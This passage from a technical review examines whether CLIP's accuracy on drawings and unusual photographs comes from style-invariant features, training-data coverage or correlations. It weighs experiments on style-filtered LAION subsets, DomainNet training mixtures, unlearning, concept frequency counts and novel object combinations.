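Most of the same team built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They used it to measure how much CLIP's scores on renditions depend on domain contamination, meaning training images in the same style as the test images.

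Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to distinguish natural images from renditions. A blurry or watermarked photograph counts as natural if its texture survives, and a cartoon figure on a real wall counts as a rendition. A tattoo is ambiguous if the photograph clearly shows the hand or back it is on. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, and the team also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

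The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set each to 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the validation images it accepted belonged to the class. At this strict setting, the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the rendition classifier found 35% of the renditions. A looser setting would have kept more images but let more drawings into the photographic set.

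The classifiers selected two new training sets from the 200 million LAION images, LAION-Natural (about 57 million images) and LAION-Rendition (about 16 million). More than 60% of the images went into neither set.

The classifiers also showed that the earlier pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. In the 2023 dataset with all close matches removed, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. The model that scored 44.1% on sketches had therefore trained on millions of drawings.

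Finally, the team cleaned the test sets, because photographs mixed in with the renditions would raise the score of a model trained only on photographs. Filtering with the strict classifiers reduced ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 images to 34,564 and ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 15,847.

One CLIP model was trained on LAION-Natural and another on a random LAION sample of the same size, with the same architecture and training settings. The random sample contained an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million renditions. The table gives average accuracy over five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions.

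| Test images | Trained on photographs only | Trained on a random LAION sample |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original test sets | 36.9% | 37.6% |
| Photographs, cleaned test sets | 39.7% | 37.0% |
| Renditions, original test sets | 22.0% | 40.7% |
| Renditions, cleaned test sets | 17.8% | 39.6% |

The photo-only model scored less than half as high as the other model on cleaned renditions, but slightly higher on cleaned photographs. Cleaning the rendition tests lowered the photo-only model's score by about 4 points and the other model's by 1, as expected if some of the original test images were photographs.

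On renditions, the photo-only models had much lower effective robustness than models trained on ordinary LAION data. The two groups were equally robust on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist almost entirely of photographs. CLIP's lead over ImageNet models on unusual photographs therefore does not depend on drawings in its training set.

### How much the photo-only model still recognized

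A score of 17.8% is low but far above chance. Each test set has between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so random guessing would average about 0.3%. Some of what the model learned from photographs evidently carries over to drawings. This may include outlines, since a sketch can keep an object's shape while losing its color and texture.

Part of the score may come from drawings that the filter missed. On separate test images, the natural-image classifier had a precision of 95%, which would leave up to 2.8 million images that aren't natural among the 57 million. The true number is probably smaller, because natural images are more common in LAION than in that test, and some of the mistakes would be ambiguous images rather than drawings. The labelling rule also counts photographs of walking signals and of objects with logos as natural, so the training data still included some simple drawn shapes.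 Both problems would raise the photo-only model's score on drawings above that of a model trained without any.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues state their result more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new domains. Later in the paper, they write that CLIP does generalize slightly, but much less than researchers had assumed. On the project's web page, they claim only that the presence of images in the tested style in the training set significantly influences CLIP's performance. The scores support the weaker claims, since the model lost a little over half of its accuracy on renditions when the drawings were removed from its training data.

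The experiment also rules out only a narrow form of the invariance account, in which CLIP learns style-invariant features from photographs alone. OpenAI's CLIP learned from photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches together, and matching all of them to similar captions might have produced features that also work in a style it had never seen. Removing every rendition removes the examples from which a model could learn such features. To test whether a model trained on many styles can handle a new one, researchers would have to leave out one style and keep the others.

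Both of the other accounts could also explain the low score. The model may fail on drawings because it has not seen any, as the coverage account holds, or because it relied on textures and backgrounds that drawings leave out, as the correlation account holds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that earlier researchers had blamed ImageNet models' failures on a reliance on texture over shape. They add that using more photographs does not seem to fix the problem.

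### Whether the filter removed more than a style

Filtering a training set by style can also change which objects and captions it contains. People draw some objects, such as dragons, far more often than they photograph anything like them, so a set of photographs may contain few examples of those objects. Without drawings, phrases such as "clip art of" or "a pencil sketch of" also become rare, leaving the text encoder fewer examples from which to learn their meaning. A model could then fail on a drawn dragon because it had too few examples to learn the word "dragon", even if it can generalize to new styles.

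Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the objects in their datasets, and they expect LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to contain different mixtures of them. The best evidence against this explanation is that the photo-only model did slightly better than the other model on cleaned photographs of largely the same classes, so it cannot have generally failed to learn the objects and their names. It could still have done much worse on a few classes without lowering its average much. Comparing accuracy on each class in photographs and in drawings would show how much this matters.

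The random sample also contained ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacked, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements. These made up between a quarter and almost two thirds of the sample, depending on how strictly the classifiers were set. The researchers expect images that mix the two styles to help a model considerably, so the 22-point difference on renditions does not come from clear renditions alone. However, when the team replaced some of the photographs in LAION-Natural with clear renditions, accuracy on drawings rose to the level reached with the random sample, so ambiguous images or missing objects are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

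### Larger training sets

The largest photo-only model learned from 57 million images. OpenAI used 400 million, and LAION's largest collection has about 5 billion. A model might learn features from a much larger set of photographs that it would not learn from a smaller set.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues reply that they saw no sign of this. They trained pairs of models on between 4 million and 57 million images and divided the photo-only model's accuracy by that of the model trained on a random sample. For most sets of renditions, this ratio was about 0.4 at every size. They also cite the earlier findings that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data and hardly at all on the amount. For the same reason, they expect their finding to hold for other model designs and training methods.

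This is a reasonable reply, but for a more accurate model, assuming a constant accuracy ratio gives a very different prediction from assuming a constant gap in effective robustness. OpenAI's best CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R. In the 57-million-image experiment, the photo-only model's average accuracy on renditions was 0.45 times the other model's. At that ratio, a photo-only version of OpenAI's CLIP would score about 40%, close to the old ResNet-101's 37.7%.

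Effective robustness instead compares accuracies on the logit scale, where 17.8% and 39.6% are 1.11 apart. Subtracting 1.11 from the logit of 88.9% gives a score of about 73%. That would be a clear loss, but the photo-only model would still be far ahead of the ResNet. Both estimates are rough because they apply an average over seven test sets to one of them. The two assumptions give fairly similar predictions at the low accuracies of the models in the study, so those models provide only weak evidence about which assumption would hold for a much larger one.

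The result is stronger evidence that ordinary CLIP models of this size recognize drawings largely because their training data included millions of them. Similar models trained without those drawings do much worse.

### Erasing a style from a trained model

Retraining a model at OpenAI's scale without a particular style would be very expensive. Son and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute called unlearning, in which further training removes something a model has learned. They wanted to know how well fine-tuning methods work on domains that are truly new to a model, and used the six domains of DomainNet as the material to unlearn.

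They trained a small released CLIP model to forget DomainNet while keeping its general abilities. To preserve those abilities, they continued ordinary CLIP training on 595,000 captioned web images. To make the model forget DomainNet, they attached a classifier to the image encoder and trained it to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. They reversed the classifier's training signal before it reached the encoder, so that the encoder learned to make the two indistinguishable. If this works perfectly, the encoder's output for a DomainNet sketch contains no more information than its output for noise.

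Son and colleagues also tested a model that had only the ordinary further training, which lets readers separate the effect of unlearning from the effect of training on a small new dataset.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Further training only | Further training and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
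| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% |

Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell by 12.4 points, almost entirely because of unlearning. Son and colleagues take the losses on DomainNet as confirmation that the method worked, since the model largely kept its performance on many other datasets. But accuracy on ImageNet's photographs also fell by 5.4 points, and the average over the 33 datasets in their wider evaluation fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. The further training caused some of this damage, including 2.2 of the 5.4 points on ImageNet.

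The table's most informative result is for ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy should have fallen sharply if the model had lost the ability to recognize sketches. It fell by only 1.6 points, less than on ImageNet's photographs, and unlearning accounts for just half of that drop. The model seems to have become worse at recognizing DomainNet's images in particular, including its photographs, without losing the ability to recognize sketches in general. This makes sense because the method treats all six domains as one group and doesn't specify which of their shared properties to remove.

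The unlearned model is therefore a poor substitute for a model that never saw drawings. Its drops in performance on DomainNet cannot show how much CLIP depends on having seen a style, because the procedure was designed to worsen performance on exactly those images and also worsened it on others. Its steady score on ImageNet-Sketch cannot support the invariance account either, because the model had learned from web sketches before unlearning and apparently kept most of what it had learned.

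## Retraining models on chosen mixtures of styles and objects

Kempf and colleagues tested whether a model trained on many styles can handle a new one, which removing every drawing from LAION could not show. They trained small CLIP models on several styles and left out only the style they wanted to test. They also chose which objects appeared in each style, so they could test new styles separately from new combinations of style and object.

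### Four training mixtures

Every model trained on photographs from the same two sources, the Flickr images and texts that Fang and colleagues had recovered for ImageNet and the photographs in DomainNet. The other images came from DomainNet's five other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw doodles). DomainNet has class labels but no captions, so the researchers generated captions from templates. About half named the style, as in "a sketch of a penguin", and the rest used a neutral word such as "image" or "picture".

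Kempf and colleagues set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing: aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. Every training mixture included photographs of these objects. The sketch test used only images of these classes, but the model chose among all 345 class names, so random guessing would score about 0.3%.

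The first four rows of the table show the main mixtures. The last row shows a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same kind of model when its training set also includes sketches of the 15 classes. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| The four other styles, all classes | 30.1% |
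| Sketches of the other 330 classes | 19.2% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3% |

The researchers kept the training sets about the same size, except that the set with only photographs was slightly smaller. Extra styles mostly replaced other images, so the differences between rows come much more from the kind of images than from their number.

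### How much the other styles help

The model in the second row had paintings and clip art of penguins in its training set but no sketches of anything, so its score measures domain generalization. The other styles closed this share of the gap between the photograph-only model and the ceiling:

$$\frac{30.1-19.5}{44.3-19.5}=\frac{10.6}{24.8}\approx 43\%$$

The model evidently learned something from the other styles that carried over to sketches, which supports a weak form of the invariance account. However, more than half of the gap remained, and the share closed depends on which score is used as the ceiling. A model trained on photographs and sketches of all classes, without the other styles, scored higher, at 50.3%, probably because a training set of the same size had room for more sketches. Measured against that score, the other styles closed only 34% of the gap.

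The benefit varied a lot between styles:

| Tested style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Tested style added too, all classes | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Quickdraw doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

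For paintings, the other styles added nothing, so Kempf and colleagues overstate their case there when their abstract calls a diversity of domains "essential" for both domain and compositional generalization. Photographs alone brought the model fairly close to the ceiling on paintings, perhaps because many paintings have about as much detail as photographs.

The researchers also added styles one at a time to a training set of photographs and sketches of the 330 other classes. Clip art and paintings raised accuracy on the held-out sketches the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered it. When clip art was the tested style, sketches helped the most. This suggests that the choice of styles matters more than their number.

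This result makes it harder to separate invariance from coverage. Training on clip art may teach a model to ignore style, or it may help with sketches because the two look alike. If variety alone taught the model to ignore style, we would expect the doodles, which look least like photographs, to have helped too. The results therefore fit a broad version of the coverage account, in which training on a similar style can partly make up for a missing one.

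Kempf and colleagues added between 5% and 80% of the available sketches of the 15 classes to the training data to find out how many a model needs to reach the ceiling. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of sketches and reached the ceiling only with all of them. A few sketches were not enough for the model to generalize fully from other styles.

### Sketches of some objects can hurt recognition of others

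Adding sketches of 330 kinds of objects to the training data lowered the model's accuracy on sketches of other objects, such as penguins, from 30.1% to 28.1% when the other styles were present, and from 19.5% to 19.2% when they were not. We would expect training on those sketches to make other sketched objects easier to recognize.

These drops are too small to show that the sketches did harm. The reported uncertainties are 1.4 points for the 30.1% score and 0.8 points for the 28.1% score. The order reversed when Kempf and colleagues started from CC12M, a larger web collection, with scores of 51.2% without the sketches and 51.7% with them. They attribute this to the sketches and clip art already in CC12M. But the order also reversed with the original photographs when they replaced CLIP's loss with SigLIP, another loss for matching images to text. The safer conclusion is that sketches of 330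 classes did not help with the other 15.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning a shortcut from the training data, where every sketch showed one of 330 classes. A model could learn that a sketch always belongs to one of them. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has never seen a sketch of a penguin but has seen sketches of another bird. The shape of a sketched penguin gives a cosine of 0.28 with the prompt for "penguin" and 0.26 with the prompt for the other bird. If pencil strokes add 0.03 to the cosine for every class the model has seen as a sketch, the other bird's score rises to 0.29 and the model picks it. Style normally affects all classes about equally, but this training set made it a spurious feature that favors some classes.

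To test this idea, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that have no counterpart in DomainNet. A model could still learn to associate sketches with those classes, but their names were not among the test answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. By the earlier measure, the increase to 36.9% closes about 70% of the gap.

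A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that the improvement came from the greater variety of the new sketches, which came from a different collection and covered up to 550 classes. Kempf and colleagues trained models on sketches from both groups of classes and then gradually removed classes that also appeared as answers in the test. Accuracy rose, with two exceptions, even though the sketches covered fewer objects.

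Despite the higher score, the model may still have tied sketches to the classes it had seen as sketches. The test no longer offered those classes as wrong answers, so the shortcut could not lead the model to choose them. Nobody can guarantee that those classes will be absent in ordinary use, because users of a zero-shot classifier choose the class names after training.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalization may also explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy on sketches in the 2023 pruning experiment, though they say other factors need ruling out. They compare the pruned data to their mixture with many styles and sketches of unrelated classes. The comparison is loose because other sketches of the tested objects could survive the pruning, and a model trained on those sketches didn't need to combine a known object with a known style in a new way.

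### The failure on doodles

The models did much worse on Quickdraw's doodles than on any other style. A model whose training data included the four other styles and doodles of 330 classes recognized 50.7% of doodles from those 330 classes but only 1.7% from the 15 held-out classes. Adding doodles of the held-out classes to the training data raised accuracy on them to 51.5%, so these doodles were not too crude to recognize.

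Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions caused the low accuracy on doodles. Doodles look so different from the other images that a model might lower its loss by matching them to the words "doodle" and "quickdraw" without connecting them to pictures of the same object in other styles. When the researchers retrained the model with captions that never named the style, the vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the held-out classes fell further, to 0.7%. The researchers now think the network's earlier layers process doodles too differently from other images.

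This is a serious problem for a strong version of the invariance account. The training set showed the held-out objects in five styles and showed 330 other objects as doodles, yet the model could hardly combine the two. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained without doodles scored only 4.8%. The coverage account predicts the pattern more easily, since accuracy was high only when the training data contained doodles of the same objects.

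### Captions compared with class labels

Fang and colleagues found that models trained on captions were about as robust as models trained on class labels, but they compared the two mainly on photographs. Kempf and colleagues repeated the comparison on their mixtures of styles, using the same image network. They trained the supervised classifiers on 895 class labels, which they got by merging the classes of ImageNet and DomainNet.

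| Training mixture | CLIP, sketches | Classifier, sketches | CLIP, clip art | Classifier, clip art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Other styles added | 30.1% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Tested style added for 330 classes | 19.2% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Both added | 28.1% | 22.2% | 27.6% | 25.0% |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP is consistently slightly more robust than the classifier. On sketches, CLIP's raw accuracy was also 2.7 to 7.2 points higher. But when the training data left out the tested style entirely, the classifier was more accurate on every style except sketches. It scored 35.7% on paintings to CLIP's 33.8%, and 10.1% on doodles to CLIP's 4.8%. Unlike effective robustness, raw accuracy is not adjusted for accuracy on photographs, but these results give little reason to think that captions help a model recognize a new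 style.

CLIP had a clearer advantage when the training data contained some images in the tested style. Adding sketches of 330 classes to the mixture of other styles lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.2 points and CLIP's by 2.0. For clip art, the classifier lost 5.8 points and CLIP gained 0.2. The classifier's accuracy rose from 22.2% to 30.1% when the researchers switched to sketches of unrelated classes. Both kinds of model seem to learn the shortcut, but it affects the classifier more.

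These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. Adding other styles to the photographs raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points for CLIP and 12.4 for the classifier, so the training images still had a larger effect than the choice between captions and labels. Captions seem to have a smaller benefit that appears mainly when some objects are missing from a style, so a test on photographs alone could easily miss it.

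The reason for this benefit is unclear. Kempf and colleagues suggest that captions contain richer information than labels. This could be true of the Flickr texts, but the captions for DomainNet's images contained only a class name and a word for the kind of picture. Half of these captions named the style, which may have helped CLIP separate it from the object. The two kinds of model also had different training schedules, which could account for some of the smaller differences.

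### Mixing photographs and renditions from LAION

DomainNet is tiny compared with the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran mixing experiments on a larger scale with LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition.

They first replaced some of the natural images with renditions, keeping the total at 57 million. Replacing almost a quarter of the natural images with 13 million renditions raised average accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on the cleaned photographic tests fell only from 39.7% to 39.0%. With all 16 million renditions, accuracy was 42.1% on renditions and 38.6% on photographs.

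The researchers then varied the ratio of natural images to renditions at several dataset sizes to find the best mixture. They plotted accuracy on natural images against accuracy on renditions and looked for the point furthest from the origin, a criterion that weights both accuracies equally. According to the text, the best mixtures have one to three natural images per rendition, but the figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image, so only an equal mixture fits both.

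The accuracies for the 57-million-image sets do not settle the matter. The distance from the origin, in percentage points, is

$$\sqrt{39.0^2+40.8^2}\approx 56.4$$

for the mixture with 13 million renditions and about 57.1 for the one with 16 million. It was still rising when the supply of renditions ran out, at one rendition for every 2.6 natural images. On either version of the result, the best mixture has a larger share of renditions than ordinary LAION data, which have roughly one for every four natural images.

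In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the set of natural images fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings, which the researchers take as evidence that photographs teach some features that also work on drawings. But a small number of renditions raised accuracy on drawings more than a much larger number of photographs did. Renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the benefit soon leveled off.

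This supports some transfer between styles, but there may be a simpler explanation. A model trained on more photographs already recognizes more drawings, so it needs less improvement to reach a given accuracy. A stronger claim would be that each added drawing helps more when the model already knows the object from photographs. Testing that would require controlling which objects appear in the added drawings, as Kempf and colleagues did. Without that control, the added drawings may have included many of the tested objects.

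### From DomainNet to the web

Kempf and colleagues' main training sets were closer to a million images than to the 400 million OpenAI used for CLIP. Their models also differ from CLIP in having learned from five drawn styles with captions written to a template. The models' scores come from only 15 classes, so a few unusual classes could change the averages.

Kempf and colleagues are confident that their findings hold across dataset sizes because they saw similar trends with base collections of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, but the trends became weaker and less regular. In single training runs on the original photographs, adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 12.2 points. The gain was 3.6 points with the web collection CC3M as the base and 2.9 points with CC12M. On clip art, adding the other styles lowered accuracy slightly with CC3M but raised it by 6.5 points with CC12M.

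According to the paper, DomainNet makes up a smaller share of the larger training sets, and both web collections already contain some drawings. The experiments with larger collections are therefore weaker tests of generalization to a new style. The "photographs only" model based on CC12M reached 48.3% on sketches, but its training data contained many sketches.

It is also hard to say whether the small models understate or overstate how well web-scale models generalize. Web data include many more styles, and a model trained on hundreds of them might handle a new one better than a model trained on four. The shortcut is probably also weaker in web data, because most common objects appear there in at least some sketches, though it could still affect objects that people rarely draw. But the failure on doodles shows that adding styles is not always enough, even when the training data include other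 objects in the tested style.

The small models provide good evidence that CLIP-type training can produce models that partly generalize to a new style, especially when the training data contain similar styles. The 43% figure is specific to these models and should not be applied to OpenAI's CLIP. A better estimate would require the same experiment on web-scale data. Kempf and colleagues propose sorting LAION by style for this purpose, but they lacked the computing power to train on it.

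## Counting objects and their combinations in the training data

Researchers can count how often each object appears in an existing model's training data and check whether accuracy rises with the counts, which takes less compute than retraining the model. They can do the same for combinations of objects. If a model is accurate on a pair of objects that never appeared together in training, it has probably learned to recognize each one separately.

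### How to count a concept

Web collections have captions but no reliable labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as an appearance of an object. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept's name and RAM++, a separate model that lists what is in an image, detected the concept in the picture.

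The second test matters because web captions often describe something other than the picture. When Udandarao and colleagues checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand, the caption was irrelevant to the image in 7% of the pairs from LAION-400M and 40.5% of those from the Flickr collection YFCC-15M. They also set the tagger to a strict threshold, preferring to miss some real appearances rather than count false ones, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

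Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, searched only the captions for each concept, but matched them more carefully. One language model listed synonyms for each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger", and a second discarded captions that used the word in another sense, such as those about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods. Both teams found that CLIP models recognize common concepts better than rare ones.

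### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections. They counted them in five training sets, the largest with 400 million pairs, and tested 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. For a concept $c$ that appears $f(c)$ times in the training data, CLIP's accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy}(c)\approx \alpha+\beta\,\log_{10} f(c)$$

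where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the model and its training set. Each tenfold increase in frequency adds about $\beta$ points. The table gives average classification accuracy for one model trained on the web collection CC12M and two trained on LAION-400M.

| Counted appearances in training | CC12M model | Smaller LAION model | Larger LAION model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
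| 1 to 10 | 25.6% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| 10 to 100 | 32.1% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45.7% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57.1% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

From the second row to the last, the larger LAION model gained 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points with successive tenfold increases in a concept's training images, an average of about 6. At that average rate, which is only a rough approximation, a concept with 100 training images would need about 10,000 to gain 12 points and a million to gain 12 more. In some of the smaller collections, accuracy fell for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that ambiguous words such as "watch" and "fly", and broad categories such as "dog", caused the drop.

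Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contain more near-matches to those concepts' test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method to remove 50 million close matches to test images from LAION, and models still did better on common concepts. According to the appendix, however, they measured similarity to ImageNet's test photographs, while the trend covers 17 classification datasets, so close matches to the other 16 could have remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

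The researchers then built "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 web images covering 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on this test. The best of the 40 models scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so stronger models had a smaller gap. Rarity may not be the only cause, because the test includes many bird species and aircraft models, such as Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310, which are hard to tell apart regardless of how many pictures a model was trained on.

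Changing the frequencies is a better way to find out whether they matter. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, trained two small CLIP models on 128 million samples each. The first got random batches. The second got batches that a program chose from a pool five times as large, favoring images that made the mix of concepts more even. The second model was more accurate, scoring 7.5% rather than 5.1% on "Let It Wag!" and 21.9% rather than 17.3% on ImageNet. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar gain on rare classes from showing them more often, even though the comparison model saw twice as many samples. Frequency therefore seems to affect accuracy directly, although more varied batches may also help by giving the model more concepts to tell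 apart.

Part of the effect depends on which name the prompt uses for an object. Parashar and colleagues replaced "cash machine" in the prompt with "ATM", which is about ten times as common in LAION's captions, and accuracy on the same photographs rose. The image vectors had not changed, so the gain came entirely from the text encoder's better representation of the more common name.

All three accounts of CLIP's accuracy predict that it is higher for objects that appear more often in the training data. On the invariance account, more pictures of polar bears help the model learn what defines a polar bear. On the coverage account, more pictures make it more likely that a new one resembles something in the training set. On the correlation account, more pictures strengthen the link between polar bears and snow, which helps on most test photographs because those also show snow. To tell the accounts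 apart, researchers have to vary an object's surroundings independently of its frequency.

### Objects that never appeared together

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test images whose objects had never occurred together in training. They took two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and used the method of Udandarao and colleagues to count 945 nouns from the captions. They counted a test sample $x$ as a new combination if each of its objects $o$ appeared somewhere in the model's training data but no single training pair contained all of them:

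$$f(o)>0 \ \text{ for every } o \text{ in } x, \qquad f_{\cap}(x)=0$$

Here $f_{\cap}(x)$ is the number of training pairs that contain all the objects in $x$. Each training set had its own list of new combinations.

The models had to match captions to photographs. In text-to-image retrieval, a model receives a caption and ranks all the photographs by cosine similarity. In the main results, it succeeds if the right photograph is among the top ten. In image-to-text retrieval, the model receives a photograph and ranks the captions.

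Wiedemer and colleagues wanted to predict success from the frequencies of the separate objects, so they combined these into a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\big(f(o_1)\cdot f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}$$

If one object appears 10,000 times in training and the other 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 100}=1{,}000$. The ordinary average would be 5,050, which barely reflects how rare the second object is.

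The researchers justify this choice by imagining a search engine that first finds all photographs with one object and then keeps those that also show the other. If the two steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is the product of their separate chances, so a low chance for either object lowers the overall chance.

They then fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that turns the average frequency into a probability of success:

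$$P(\text{success}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta f_{\text{avg}}(x))}}$$

In text-to-image retrieval, 17% to 44% of samples were new combinations, depending on the training set, and the models did about as well on them as on known combinations. In image-to-text retrieval, the models did somewhat worse on new combinations but still did well. Success rose with average frequency for both kinds of combination, across several model designs and training sets. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to recognize each object independently and can recombine what it has learned.

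This is the best evidence from counting that CLIP distinguishes objects from the things they usually appear with. A model that needed those things to recognize an object should have done clearly worse on new combinations.

The researchers' further claim that rare objects are the bottleneck is less well supported. The geometric mean gives a pair with 10,000 and 100 appearances the same score as a pair with 1,000 each, so a common object can make up for a rare one. A good fit with the geometric mean therefore does not show that the rarer object sets the limit.

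### How new the combinations were

A combination with a count of zero may still have appeared in training. The larger LAION model scored 60.4% on concepts with no counted appearances and 58.9% on concepts with one to ten, which suggests that many of the concepts counted as absent were in the data.

Pairs are easier to miss than single objects because the caption must name both objects and the tagger must find both. Suppose two objects appear together in ten training images, and the method detects each object in 30% of the images that show it. If the misses are independent, the method detects both objects in 9% of those images. The chance of missing the pair in all ten images is then $0.91^{10}$, or about 39%.

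Captions also leave out background objects. Wiedemer and colleagues say this is why 89% to 98% of the samples in image-to-text retrieval counted as new combinations. A photograph captioned "wireless mouse" may also show a keyboard, but the method would not count it as a picture of both. Such an image could still teach CLIP to treat a keyboard as a cue for the word "mouse", so the counts miss many of the pairings that matter most to the correlation account.

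Samples with more than two objects raise another problem. A photograph of a dog, a kite and an umbrella counts as new if no training sample contained all three, even if the model often saw dogs with kites and kites with umbrellas. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave partial combinations to later work.

A model may also find the right photograph by recognizing only one of the objects. If a caption mentions a saxophone and a bench, and only three photographs in the collection show a saxophone, recognizing saxophones is enough to put the right one in the top ten. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In that study, CLIP appeared to start from the most prominent object and encode the rest of the scene as its context. When a plane or a bus dominated a picture, maps of the image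 regions that contributed to CLIP's score for "person" often highlighted the wrong places.

Wiedemer and colleagues saw similar trends when they counted a success only if the correct photograph ranked first. This stricter rule makes it harder, but still possible, for a model to succeed by recognizing only one of the two objects. A better test would add photographs that show each object without the other, so that a model would have to recognize both.

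Even a model that recognizes both objects may not match each one to its properties. Given a red cube and a blue ball, it could detect "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" without connecting the colors to the shapes. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP's way of connecting properties does not carry over to new combinations. Small CLIP-style models trained on artificial scenes did learn to connect properties in new combinations, but only after training on about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. Success in retrieving photographs of new object pairs is therefore not evidence that a model can match properties to objects, which is harder.

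### Objects in unlikely company

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favorable result. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares of captions with each word, and $p(a,b)$ is the share with both. If each of two words occurs in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% by chance. If they occur together in 0.1% instead, the PMI is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps a pair from scoring low just because its words are rare. Qu and Xie scale the counts differently, which shifts every score by the same amount.

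In their first experiment, Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another concept. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator turned the caption into a picture. A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on identifying the ImageNet class in each picture. It recognized a banana in a breakfast scene, for instance, but mistook a microphone in a carpenter's hand for a marimba.

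Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation this high must be based on averages over groups of pictures, so PMI would predict individual answers much less accurately. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest.

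Image generators also learn from web data, so they may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie acknowledge this, although they found the pictures realistic. In a second experiment, they took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of another object at a random position in each. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points.

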